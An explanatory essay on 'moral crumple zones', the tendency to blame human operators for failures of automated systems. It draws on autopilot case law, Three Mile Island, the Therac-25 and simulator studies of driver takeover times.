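# Moral crumple zones: who is blamed when automated systems hand control to people

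## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is the position of a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure out of proportion to their control over it. The term comes from car design, where a crumple zone is the part of the car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people may serve a similar function in highly automated systems. A pilot, plant operator or driver takes the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by intention.

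In a moral crumple zone, as she defines it, people misattribute responsibility to someone "who had limited control", which protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". She claims that over the twentieth century engineers moved more and more of the work of flying a plane or running a plant from people to machines, and so, indirectly, to those who designed, certified and managed the machines. Control became more widely distributed, but responsibility, she writes, "has not scaled accordingly" and has stayed with whoever is at the controls.

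Many of the disputes are about a handover, in which an automated system passes control to a human, with or without warning. A takeover request is the system's signal for the human to resume control. A design has variable autonomy if the split of control between machine and human changes during operation. An airliner's autopilot is an example, since the crew can switch it on and off and it can also disconnect by itself.

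The engineering body SAE International grades car automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. People commonly call such systems driver assistance, although SAE keeps that name for Level 1, where the car either steers or controls its speed, but not both. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions without anyone watching it, but a person must take over on request. A driver who looks away has therefore failed at the task at Level 2, but has done nothing wrong at Level 3 until the request comes.

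### From autopilot lawsuits to a general idea

The idea grew out of legal history. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) reviewed the American legal history of aviation autopilots and, more briefly, of cruise control in cars. Almost from the start, newspapers presented the autopilot as a replacement for the crew. A 1916 headline announced a device that "makes airships foolproof", and when a US military plane crossed the Atlantic automatically in 1947, a magazine reported that most of the crew played cards and read books. If the machine was flying the plane, one would expect its designers to carry more of the liability for a crash.

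The courts applied existing law to autopilots without any such shift. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed after trying to land in the wake of a large jet, and the court blamed the pilot, who had not engaged the autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that an unguarded switch had let an airliner's crew turn off the autopilot without knowing it. The suit against the manufacturer, Bendix, failed because the equipment manual had warned of the danger. In 1969, Milton Packin contested a New Jersey speeding ticket on the ground that cruise control was operating the car. The court answered that a motorist who entrusts the car to an automatic device is still driving it.

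The aviation rulings rest on one sentence of federal regulation, under which the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Elish and Hwang read this to mean that the pilot is responsible for the flight whether he uses the autopilot, leaves it off, misuses it or acts on faulty information from it.

Court rulings have not been uniform. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a malfunctioning autopilot had thrown the plane into a violent manoeuvre and injured a passenger. A California appeals court overturned the jury's verdict for the airline, holding that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In another case, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer Piper on evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned at the point of disengagement. Such evidence seldom survives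 a crash, which helps explain why plaintiffs rarely win against autopilot manufacturers. In the early cases the defendant was typically the airline, so the pilot personally bore the finding of error more than the financial liability.

Elish and Hwang called the operator in this position a "liability sponge", who absorbs the liability for actions spread across a whole system. They expected the same to happen with self-driving cars, where existing rules would continue to place liability on the nearest human without a legal crisis.

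The crumple zone came next. Elish presented an early version at a conference in 2015, posted a preprint in April 2016, and published the journal article in 2019. The concept shifts the argument from the courts to news coverage and adds a beneficiary, which the sponge lacked. By 2019, her cases included the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Elish does not argue against automation itself, and she notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer.

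### Three Mile Island

Her fullest example, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is older than either. The plant used two separate loops of water. The primary loop picked up heat from the reactor core and passed it through thin tubes in the steam generators to the secondary loop, whose water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. If the secondary loop stopped, the primary loop could not shed its heat.

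That happened around 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, while maintenance workers were trying to clear a clogged pipe. The secondary water stopped flowing, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, and pressure in the primary loop rose. A relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it jammed open, and cooling water began to escape as steam.

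According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was shut. But the indicator light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so the staff judged it from the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. That level was rising because steam bubbles forming in the reactor were pushing water into the tank.

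Emergency pumps had meanwhile started automatically and were pouring water in. The operators' training had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely. They thought the system held too much water, so they shut down one pump and cut the other back to a trickle. Without enough water, the core overheated. Somebody closed a backup valve 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had stuck. By Elish's account, more than a third of the uranium in the core melted, although the NRC reports that the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

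Elish writes that the operators' actions made the accident worse. But she argues that they decided wrongly because they had wrong information, and that the causes extended well beyond the control room. Plant managers had workers test valves and record the tests in ways that saved time and money. The pipe had been clogging for weeks, and management chose not to shut the reactor down to deal with it. The sociologist Charles Perrow made Three Mile Island his model of a "normal accident", which a system of tightly linked parts will eventually produce no matter who is on shift.

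The operators had some of the information they needed, buried among more than a hundred alarms, and her account is a little too generous to them. Two lights showed that other valves, shut two days earlier for a test, were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators, though she writes that no indicator did. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. The drain pipe below the stuck valve was also far hotter than the temperature at which the written procedures called for suspicion, but the crew discounted this because a small leak had made the pipe run hot before.

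The public story was simpler and focused on operator error. On 11 April, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Six days earlier, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) had listed six potential "human, design and mechanical failures". An Associated Press report the following month opened with operators who had "inadvertently turned what could have been a minor accident into a major one", and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. The President's Commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have remained a minor incident without human failures. Twenty years later, a journalist in a television documentary still said that if the operators had kept their hands off the pumps, "the plant would have saved itself".

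This shows that the story of operator error appeared early and lasted. It is harder to say how dominant it was, because Elish quotes a few telling headlines but does not count the coverage. The interested parties also did not assign blame as neatly as the metaphor suggests. Four months after the accident, Time reported that the regulator's own staff blamed human error for the worst of it. In its film on the accident, the utility cited "equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures". This is less surprising than it looks, because the operators were the utility's employees and blaming them would not have cleared it.

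### The Therac-25, and when to expect the pattern

Elish does not think that every automated system produces a crumple zone, and she gives an example in which the blame did not fall on the operator. The Therac-25 was a computerised radiation therapy machine involved in six known accidents in the 1980s, all of them massive overdoses. On her account, a technician who quickly typed a wrong series of commands could cause the machine to release radiation while the display showed that no dose had been delivered, so the technician would then deliver another.

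The person in this case made the first mistake and was closest to the harm. Yet the lawsuits were against the manufacturer, the fault was found in the software, and the *New York Times* attributed a fatal dose to "Computer Mistake" in a June 1986 headline.

Elish draws three conditions from this contrast that she would expect to produce a moral crumple zone. The first is a sudden, highly publicised accident, where people settle on a culprit before investigators have finished. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. The second is an operator who could see that something was wrong. The staff at Three Mile Island knew that the plant was malfunctioning but lacked the information or authority to fix it, whereas the Therac-25 technician had no sign of trouble except patients saying they felt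 pain. The third is a system that performed as its designers intended. Unless the machine plainly broke its specification, which would explain the harm, the human is the only part left that could have failed.

These conjectures are sensible, but three or four cases chosen to illustrate an idea cannot also test it. The last condition fits Elish's main example poorly, since a valve that jams open is not performing as designed. She must mean the larger system of automatic shutdown, backup pumps, and people standing by with a particular set of gauges. Whether the system performed "as designed" then depends on where one draws its boundary, and each side in a dispute will draw it to suit itself.

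The pattern may require a human decision that onlookers can easily imagine going differently. They can picture the operators leaving the pumps on, but not the technician reacting to an overdose that the screen did not show.

### Why it is more than scapegoating

In a moral crumple zone, as Elish describes it, the arrangement for assigning fault is in place before the accident. No one has to pick out a person to blame, as people do with a scapegoat, often knowing better. Her clearest illustration is the certification of autopilots. Under 2011 guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, an autopilot must leave a pilot who has recognised a malfunction three seconds to correct it in climb, cruise or descent, and one second in manoeuvring or approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported those figures.

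An autopilot that gives the pilot the required time to take over has met its certification standard. No standard covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot, so if that interaction causes a crash, the pilot appears, by elimination, to be the part that failed. Investigators, the manufacturer and the press can all apply the rules honestly and fairly and still blame the pilot.

That argument is about structure, but most of her evidence is about perception. She examines how people, mainly in the United States, understand fault, and leaves theories of legal liability to others. She suggests, but does not measure, two ways perception could influence the law. Media accounts and official accident reports could carry ideas of fault into formal proceedings, and people who believe they caused an accident may never use their legal rights.

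### Three claims under one name

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate four senses of the word. A person may be a cause of an event, have duties that go with a role, be liable to legal sanction, or be morally responsible.

The Kemeny Commission's remark about human failures belongs to the first sense. The accident would have stayed small if the operators had left the pumps alone, or if the relief valve had closed. Both statements are about causes, and neither is enough to decide who deserved blame.

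Moral responsibility, blame and liability are different things. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for an outcome. Blame means other people holding a person at fault, rightly or wrongly. Liability means having to answer for the outcome in law. A company can be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, when nobody in it did anything wrong, and newspapers can blame a person whom no court ever holds liable. MIT Technology Review, in an article on Elish, distinguished who deserves the blame when an algorithm causes harm from who actually gets it, and described her work as addressing the second question.

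A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can justly be held responsible. Philosophers who believe in such gaps usually say they arise when nobody involved could sufficiently foresee or control a machine's behaviour.

Elish studies how people find someone to hold responsible even when responsibility is hard to place. She starts from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 named four barriers to accountability in computing: the many hands involved in any system, the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the ownership of software without liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Moss and colleagues, revisits the four barriers for machine learning. Elish says the moral crumple zone describes how an operator comes to fill the gaps in accountability, but does not explain why those gaps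 exist.

People who invoke moral crumple zones may be making any of three claims. The strongest is wrongful blame, which means the operator did nothing wrong but was blamed anyway. A more modest claim is excess blame, which means the operator did something wrong but took more blame than their fault and degree of control could justify. The third is escaped blame, which means only that other people who were also at fault, such as designers, managers or regulators, avoided blame. Elish's wording allows all three, and writers easily shift from one to another because in a bad case they may all be true. But the claims are independent, so each needs its own evidence.

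Others can escape blame even when the operator deserves all the criticism they get, so showing that a driver was careless doesn't settle whether this happened. That depends on what happened to everyone else involved. This makes Three Mile Island an awkward founding case. According to the NRC, public fear and distrust increased after the accident, managers came under closer scrutiny, and regulators required changes to training and control-room instruments. The operators may have taken blame, but the technology was hardly protected. The Therac-25 accidents show that people can also escape blame when no operator takes it for them. Nissenbaum argued that the number of programmers and executives involved had hidden the responsibility of particular individuals inside the company.

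Judging whether someone received too much blame requires a comparison, which is difficult because people don't split a fixed amount of blame. Two people who plan a crime together, for example, can each be wholly to blame for it. Saying that an operator took more than a fair share therefore means roughly that others with at least as much control did no better and were blamed less. The early headlines about Three Mile Island support that claim fairly well.

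Wrongful blame is the hardest of the three to establish. It requires showing that a competent person in the same seat, with the same instruments and the same amount of time, could not reasonably have done better, and that the operator had not created the difficulty by an earlier choice. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty attached to a role should be one that its holder can carry out, given their abilities and the support available. Their example of a duty that fails this test is taking over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

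## What can a person do in the seconds after a handover?

Whether an operator was wrongly blamed depends partly on what a competent person could have done in the time available. Psychologists and engineers have measured part of this, mostly by putting drivers in simulators, switching off the automation and timing their responses.

The time budget runs from the takeover request, or the first sign of failure, to the moment when harm can no longer be avoided. In driving experiments, researchers usually measure it up to when the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed, so it has to cover the time to brake or swerve as well as the time to react. How well a person uses those seconds depends heavily on what they were doing in the minutes and months before.

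### Why monitoring makes people worse at taking over

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process partly because they think the human operator is unreliable, but leave that same operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Her central claim is that only someone who has been controlling the process all along can take over well.

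A person monitoring an automated system loses attention first. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. People also monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails, which is called automation complacency, and they don't have to be lazy to do this. Each time they check and find nothing wrong, they have a little more reason to think the check was unnecessary, and this happens more often with a more reliable machine. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but someone has to notice if it breaks.

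Skill decays too, especially in timing and in judging how strongly to adjust the controls. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice after taking over, overcorrecting and then being unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. This happens when something is wrong with the process and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of monitors was relying on skills learned under manual control, which their successors would never acquire.

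A person in control also keeps a mental picture of the situation, made up of predictions and half-made decisions more than raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a phone at motorway speed has to act without that preparation.

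The person may also be wrong about what the machine is doing, which engineers call mode confusion. Many driver-assistance systems switch off when the driver brakes or turns the wheel slightly. One user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said it was easy to switch off Tesla's Autopilot by accident while trying to show the car that their hands were on the wheel. A driver who misses the change believes the car is steering when nobody is. According to the plaintiff in *Goldsmith*, the airliner's crew were in the same position.

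Finally, automation can hide a fault while it develops. A controller that compensates for a growing problem keeps the readings normal until it no longer can, so the person takes over only once the problem is severe.

The evidence from driving is more mixed than this theory suggests. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, note that earlier simulator studies found no major difference in hazard perception between manual and Level 2 drivers. But in one of those studies, a 40-minute one, performance declined more steeply under automation as the drive went on. This is roughly what one would expect if long uneventful periods, rather than automation itself, impair performance.

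### From the warning to stable control

A takeover has several steps, some of which overlap. The driver notices the request, looks at the road, works out what is happening, decides whether to brake or steer, moves their hands and feet to the controls, and acts. They then have to regain steady control of the car. With five to seven seconds of warning, drivers in simulators tend to look up within about a second and touch the wheel within about two. Understanding the scene is harder to time because no sensor records when it happens.

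Many later studies copied parts of the experiment in *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while they did a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The experimenters told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled for help. After about 14 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a crash in the driver's own lane, and a tone and an icon prompted the driver to take over. Half the drivers got this warning 5 seconds before they would have reached the crash, and half got it 7 seconds before. A separate group drove the same route manually, without a warning tone.

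Drivers given 5 seconds first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, and drivers given 7 seconds after 3.10 seconds. For steering, the times were 2.27 and 3.65 seconds. Drivers with more time therefore reacted more slowly, but they still had some of the extra two seconds left for the manoeuvre itself. The manual drivers in the 5-second condition reacted after about 1.2 seconds once the researchers excluded one outlier, but this figure comes from only a handful of people.

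The automated drivers also handled the car more roughly. Their peak accelerations were more than twice those of the manual drivers in the 5-second condition and about three times as high in the 7-second condition. Two drivers with 5 seconds swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. Gold and colleagues point out that some of these successful takeovers could have ended in collisions if a car had been in the blind spot.

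The researchers conclude that shorter warnings produce faster but generally worse reactions. However, the difference in acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not statistically significant, so the conclusion rests mainly on the missed mirror and shoulder checks, the heavier braking and the few extreme swerves and stops. There is better evidence that automated drivers, who had not been watching the road, still performed worse than manual drivers even with seven seconds' warning.

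Most such experiments stop timing at the driver's first deliberate movement of the brake or wheel. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, continued measuring after that point. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. In both, drivers made few steering corrections for the first 10 seconds, then a burst of them, and their steering settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds. They steered better when the automation switched off at regular intervals.

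That last difference is hard to interpret because the irregular switch-offs were less predictable but also happened when drivers were not looking, and the design cannot separate the two. Unsettled steering also does not mean that the driver would have crashed, since the drivers did not face an emergency in that first minute. But for about half a minute after a handover, a person apparently does not drive normally, even though they are formally the driver and would be held responsible for a crash.

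Merat and colleagues also found that drivers could learn. By the third time the system had switched off because they were looking away, around half of them kept their eyes towards the road enough to prevent it from happening again. Drivers evidently become less complacent when looking away has consequences, but it seldom has any when the system rarely fails.

### How widely the times vary

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control of a simulated car when prompted, with no obstacle ahead and no time pressure. The drivers responded more slowly, and their times varied more, when they were reading a newspaper than when they were monitoring the system. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. The requests came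 30 to 45 seconds apart, so even the slowest drivers were unlikely to be surprised by them. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton said that designers should accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median.

In the largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

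Comparing conditions within the same study, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. After one takeover in the experiment, drivers were about a second faster the next time. Drivers given more time to take over were 1.35 seconds slower, which the researchers attribute partly to motivation, since drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. A takeover time therefore reflects both what a person can do and what the situation seems to demand, so it is not a direct measure of human limits.

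These averages are a poor standard for judging an individual driver, for several reasons:

- Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Simulators may slow people down, because nothing is really at stake.
- Participants know that they are in a takeover experiment, and 92 of the studies tested the same people in more than one condition. This probably makes them faster than a driver whose car has behaved perfectly for a year.
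- Drivers who never reacted at all have no takeover time, so the averages leave them out.
- The slowest people cause the accidents. Zhang and colleagues say that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reinforce the last point in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. They found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget based on the average will be too short for a fair number of drivers. They also calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half of Zhang and colleagues' figure. The drivers and situations may have differed as much as the setting, so this doesn't prove that people are faster in real cars, but it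 does make it unwise to apply a simulator average to a real crash.

Researchers have not settled on how much time to give people to take over. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) used a 5-second warning because earlier work had found that drivers could begin to respond in that time. The simulated car in *Highly automated driving* (2025) allowed 8 seconds. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), where participants lay back and could sleep during some drives, the car gave 30 seconds and then stopped by itself.

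Some real cars give drivers far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two vehicles in situations that their steering systems could not handle. On average, the takeover request came 0.56 seconds before one vehicle left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Both times are shorter than the fastest group average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. A driver who was watching the lane might have seen the car drifting before the warning, but one who relied on the warning had almost no chance of reacting in time.

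### Watching the hazard and still crashing

One defence of automation is that Level 2 requires drivers to watch the road, so the operator in Tempe failed by being distracted, and an attentive one would have coped. Victor and colleagues tested something close to this claim in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), with 106 drivers in real cars on a test track. After 30 minutes of reliable automated driving, the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag.

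Reminders to supervise the system kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duties did not prevent this either. The researchers' explanation is that these drivers noticed the object but expected the car to deal with it, and did not understand in time that they had to act.

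People on a test track may also assume that the experimenters won't let them hit anything dangerous, which could have inflated the number of crashes. I would still give this result more weight than any average reaction time, because it undermines the idea that you can verify drivers' attention by watching them. Video of these drivers would have shown them doing everything a supervising driver is visibly supposed to do, and an investigator or a jury might conclude from it that they saw the danger and did nothing.

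Lee and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern on simulated city streets. Their 48 participants drove both manually and with a hands-off Level 2 system. The researchers told them that the system could not detect hazards and that they had to intervene themselves. When driving manually, most people reacted to a possible hazard, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, before it became a real one, but with the automation on they tended to wait until it had. The hazards that materialised left 2 to 4 seconds before a collision, so waiting used up much of the time they had to respond.

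### How much warning does a driver need?

A simple calculation shows what these reaction times mean on the road. Suppose a car travels at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle, and the driver starts braking *t* seconds after the warning, with a constant deceleration *a*. The car covers a distance of *vt* before the braking starts and another *v*²/(2*a*) while it comes to a stop. If the time budget is *T*, the obstacle is *vT* away at the moment of the warning. The car stops in time if *vT* is at least *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), and dividing by *v* gives:

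*T* ≥ *t* + *v*/(2*a*)

At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) with hard braking of 8 m/s², the braking term is 2.1 seconds, so a driver who reacts in 3 seconds needs at least 5.1 seconds of warning. The table gives the same calculation for some of the measured times.

| Reaction time | Seconds | Warning needed | Distance to obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first braking with a 5 s warning, Gold and colleagues | 2.06 | 4.1 s | 138 m |
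| Mean of all group averages, Zhang and colleagues | 2.72 | 4.8 s | 160 m |
| Round figure for the example | 3.0 | 5.1 s | 169 m |
| Slowest group average, Zhang and colleagues | 19.79 | 21.9 s | 729 m |
| Slowest driver, Eriksson and Stanton | 25.7 | 27.8 s | 926 m |

The two slowest times come from people who had no reason to hurry, so they probably overstate what those drivers would have needed in an emergency. But those drivers were also awake, sober volunteers who knew a request was coming. Somebody who has dozed off in a Level 3 car could plausibly be slower, and the car's sensors would have to recognise an obstacle from most of a kilometre away to give that person time to stop.

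The formula also underestimates the time a driver needs, because it assumes full braking from the first instant. On a slippery road that allowed only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the braking term would double to 4.2 seconds. Swerving can take less time than stopping, but it requires knowing what is in the next lane, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere does not know that.

Small differences in reaction time have very large effects when a driver barely has time to stop. With a 5-second warning at 120 km/h, a driver who brakes after 2.9 seconds stops just short of the obstacle. One who brakes after 3 seconds hits it at about 24 km/h, and one who brakes after 4 seconds hits it at about 87 km/h. The first and last drivers differ by about a second, which is well within the ordinary variation between people in these experiments. Judging the last driver by the outcome makes the failure look much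 worse than the reaction time alone would suggest.

Longer warnings would help up to a point, but Liang and colleagues found that very early requests add little safety and that drivers may treat them as false alarms. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026) proposes that a Level 3 car should make a version of this calculation itself. The car would add up the time the driver needs to react, take the controls and stabilise the car, then compare the total with the time left before the car gets too close to the hazard. If the driver needs more time than that, the car would intensify the warning and also brake or take evasive action on its own.

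Decades earlier, Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She argued that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

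## How can one tell whether the blamed person had control?

Reaction times show how quickly people usually respond after a handover. Whether a particular operator deserved blame also depends on what that person knew and how they came to be in that position.

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually blamed someone for an outcome only if the person had some control over it and knew, or was able to know, what was happening and what might follow. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge. Not knowing does not excuse someone who could easily have found out. Porter and colleagues treat control and knowledge as the normal conditions for responsibility, and observe that the people who build and use AI meet them less obviously.

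When a failing system returns control of a car, the driver can operate the wheel and pedals as soon as their hands and feet reach them, but may not be able to prevent a crash. One test is whether anything the driver could have done, after first being able to notice trouble and allowing for an ordinary delay in reacting, would have prevented the harm. If nothing would have, the driver did not control the outcome.

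The driver also has to know that they are now driving, roughly what has gone wrong, and which response would help. A driver in mode confusion does not even know that they are driving.

Having control is different from knowing that one needs to act. The test-track drivers who hit an object they were looking at had time to brake but did not understand that they needed to. A driver given half a second's warning may understand the danger perfectly and be unable to do anything about it. An investigator who asks only whether the driver saw the hazard will miss why each driver failed to avoid it.

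### Authority without ability

After a crash, it is much easier to prove that a person had formal authority to intervene than that they could have intervened in time. A manual or a regulation names the person who may override the machine, and anyone can see that the vehicle has a brake pedal. People may therefore be tempted to treat this authority as proof that the person could have acted in time.

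*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that being "in the loop" is not enough for control. An operator may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose deliberate actions make a large difference may lack the right kind of control if they cannot respond properly in the circumstances or judge what the system can do. This also matters in court, because some civil liability requires only a causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

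The cognitive engineer David Woods had earlier described a double bind between responsibility and authority, in which an organisation holds a person responsible for a result but does not give them the authority to control the process that produces it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) adds that people can have too little influence even with full authority. The automation may be too opaque for them to know when to intervene. Chance events in the machine or its surroundings may also mean that a person who is free to override every decision barely changes how often things go wrong.

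Engineers on HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, turned the double bind into a design rule in the early 2010s. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability here means being able to notice what is happening, choose a suitable action and carry it out, and it includes having resources such as time. Whoever has more control should carry more responsibility, and where a machine has more control, the responsibility falls on the people behind it. The same rule applies when a parent and a young child cross a road. The child cannot judge traffic, so the parent decides when to cross and is responsible for that decision. In the engineers' extreme example of a violation, a system does all the work while the human keeps all the responsibility.

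They also broke the rule knowingly. In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, the HAVEit design let the automation take over, but the driver kept the authority to override it because the law at the time required this. The driver therefore had authority but could not use it well. After a crash, a lawyer could cite that authority as evidence that the driver was in charge.

The rule is more useful for stopping designers from giving people duties they cannot perform than for measuring responsibility, because ability and responsibility have no common unit. If one applied it only to the moment of a crash, it would excuse a drunk driver, whose ability by then is very low, so a fair judgement also has to consider what happened earlier.

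### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account does look at what happened earlier. They try to define meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022) explains in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the term is supposed to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

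A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed this condition. It gave the right answers by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking, because the system may have been responding to something that only happened to accompany the right answer.

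The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The requirement that one person meet both parts matters. In one of their military examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it properly. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Each group understands only part of the situation, so a responsibility gap results. The same could easily happen with driver assistance. The engineers may know exactly where the system fails and regard the driver as responsible, while the driver accepts this but thinks the car is better than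 it is. That driver is then an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone.

These conditions apply to a system as a whole, so they are not enough to determine whether the blamed person had control. A car might respond properly to the reasons of its designers and of the legislators who wrote the traffic rules, and its behaviour might be traceable to a well-informed engineer. It would satisfy both conditions even if the person in the driver's seat could do nothing. To judge blame with this account, one has to ask to whom the car's behaviour can be traced.

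### Was the operator at fault earlier?

The drunk driver is the standard case for the prior-fault argument, which holds that a person without control at the moment of harm can still be to blame for an earlier choice that led to it. For someone who monitors a machine, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The person accepted the job of watching the system.
2. Their training or instructions had told them that it could fail and that they would then have to act.
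3. They could have kept watching, but they looked away.
4. Because they looked away, they could not act in time when the system failed.
5. They are therefore to blame for looking away, and also for the harm if they could have foreseen it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar argument about pilots. An airliner's collision-avoidance system can swerve the plane in a split-second emergency, and the pilot normally defers to it but can override it. The pilot ought to check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they may have to do. If they skip this check and later cannot avoid a collision, their responsibility comes from having skipped it.

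The argument holds where its premises are true, so the dispute is mostly about whether they are. The first two are stronger for a trained employee than for a private car owner, whose only instruction may have been a manual and a warning on a screen. The fourth needs evidence about whether an attentive person would have prevented the harm. If an attentive driver would have crashed too, looking away was still a fault, but it did not determine whether the crash happened.

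Critics of automation attack the third premise, and Bainbridge's evidence on vigilance supports them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, likewise describe monitoring as the hardest part of a supervisor's job to keep doing well, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. If nobody can watch a nearly faultless machine for hours, a person who fails to do so has not fallen short of any standard that others meet.

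That objection is stronger for a person whose mind wanders than for one who decides to watch a video on a phone, since people don't decide to lose concentration. Attention does respond somewhat to incentives, though. The simulator drivers whose automation switched off when they looked away soon learned to look away less. So it is reasonable to demand that a person monitoring an automated system avoid obvious distractions, but unreasonable to demand that they stay vigilant for hours without a lapse. In practice, distraction and wandering attention are hard to separate, because boredom is one reason people reach for the phone, and an operator who had left it alone might still have stared at the road without taking much in.

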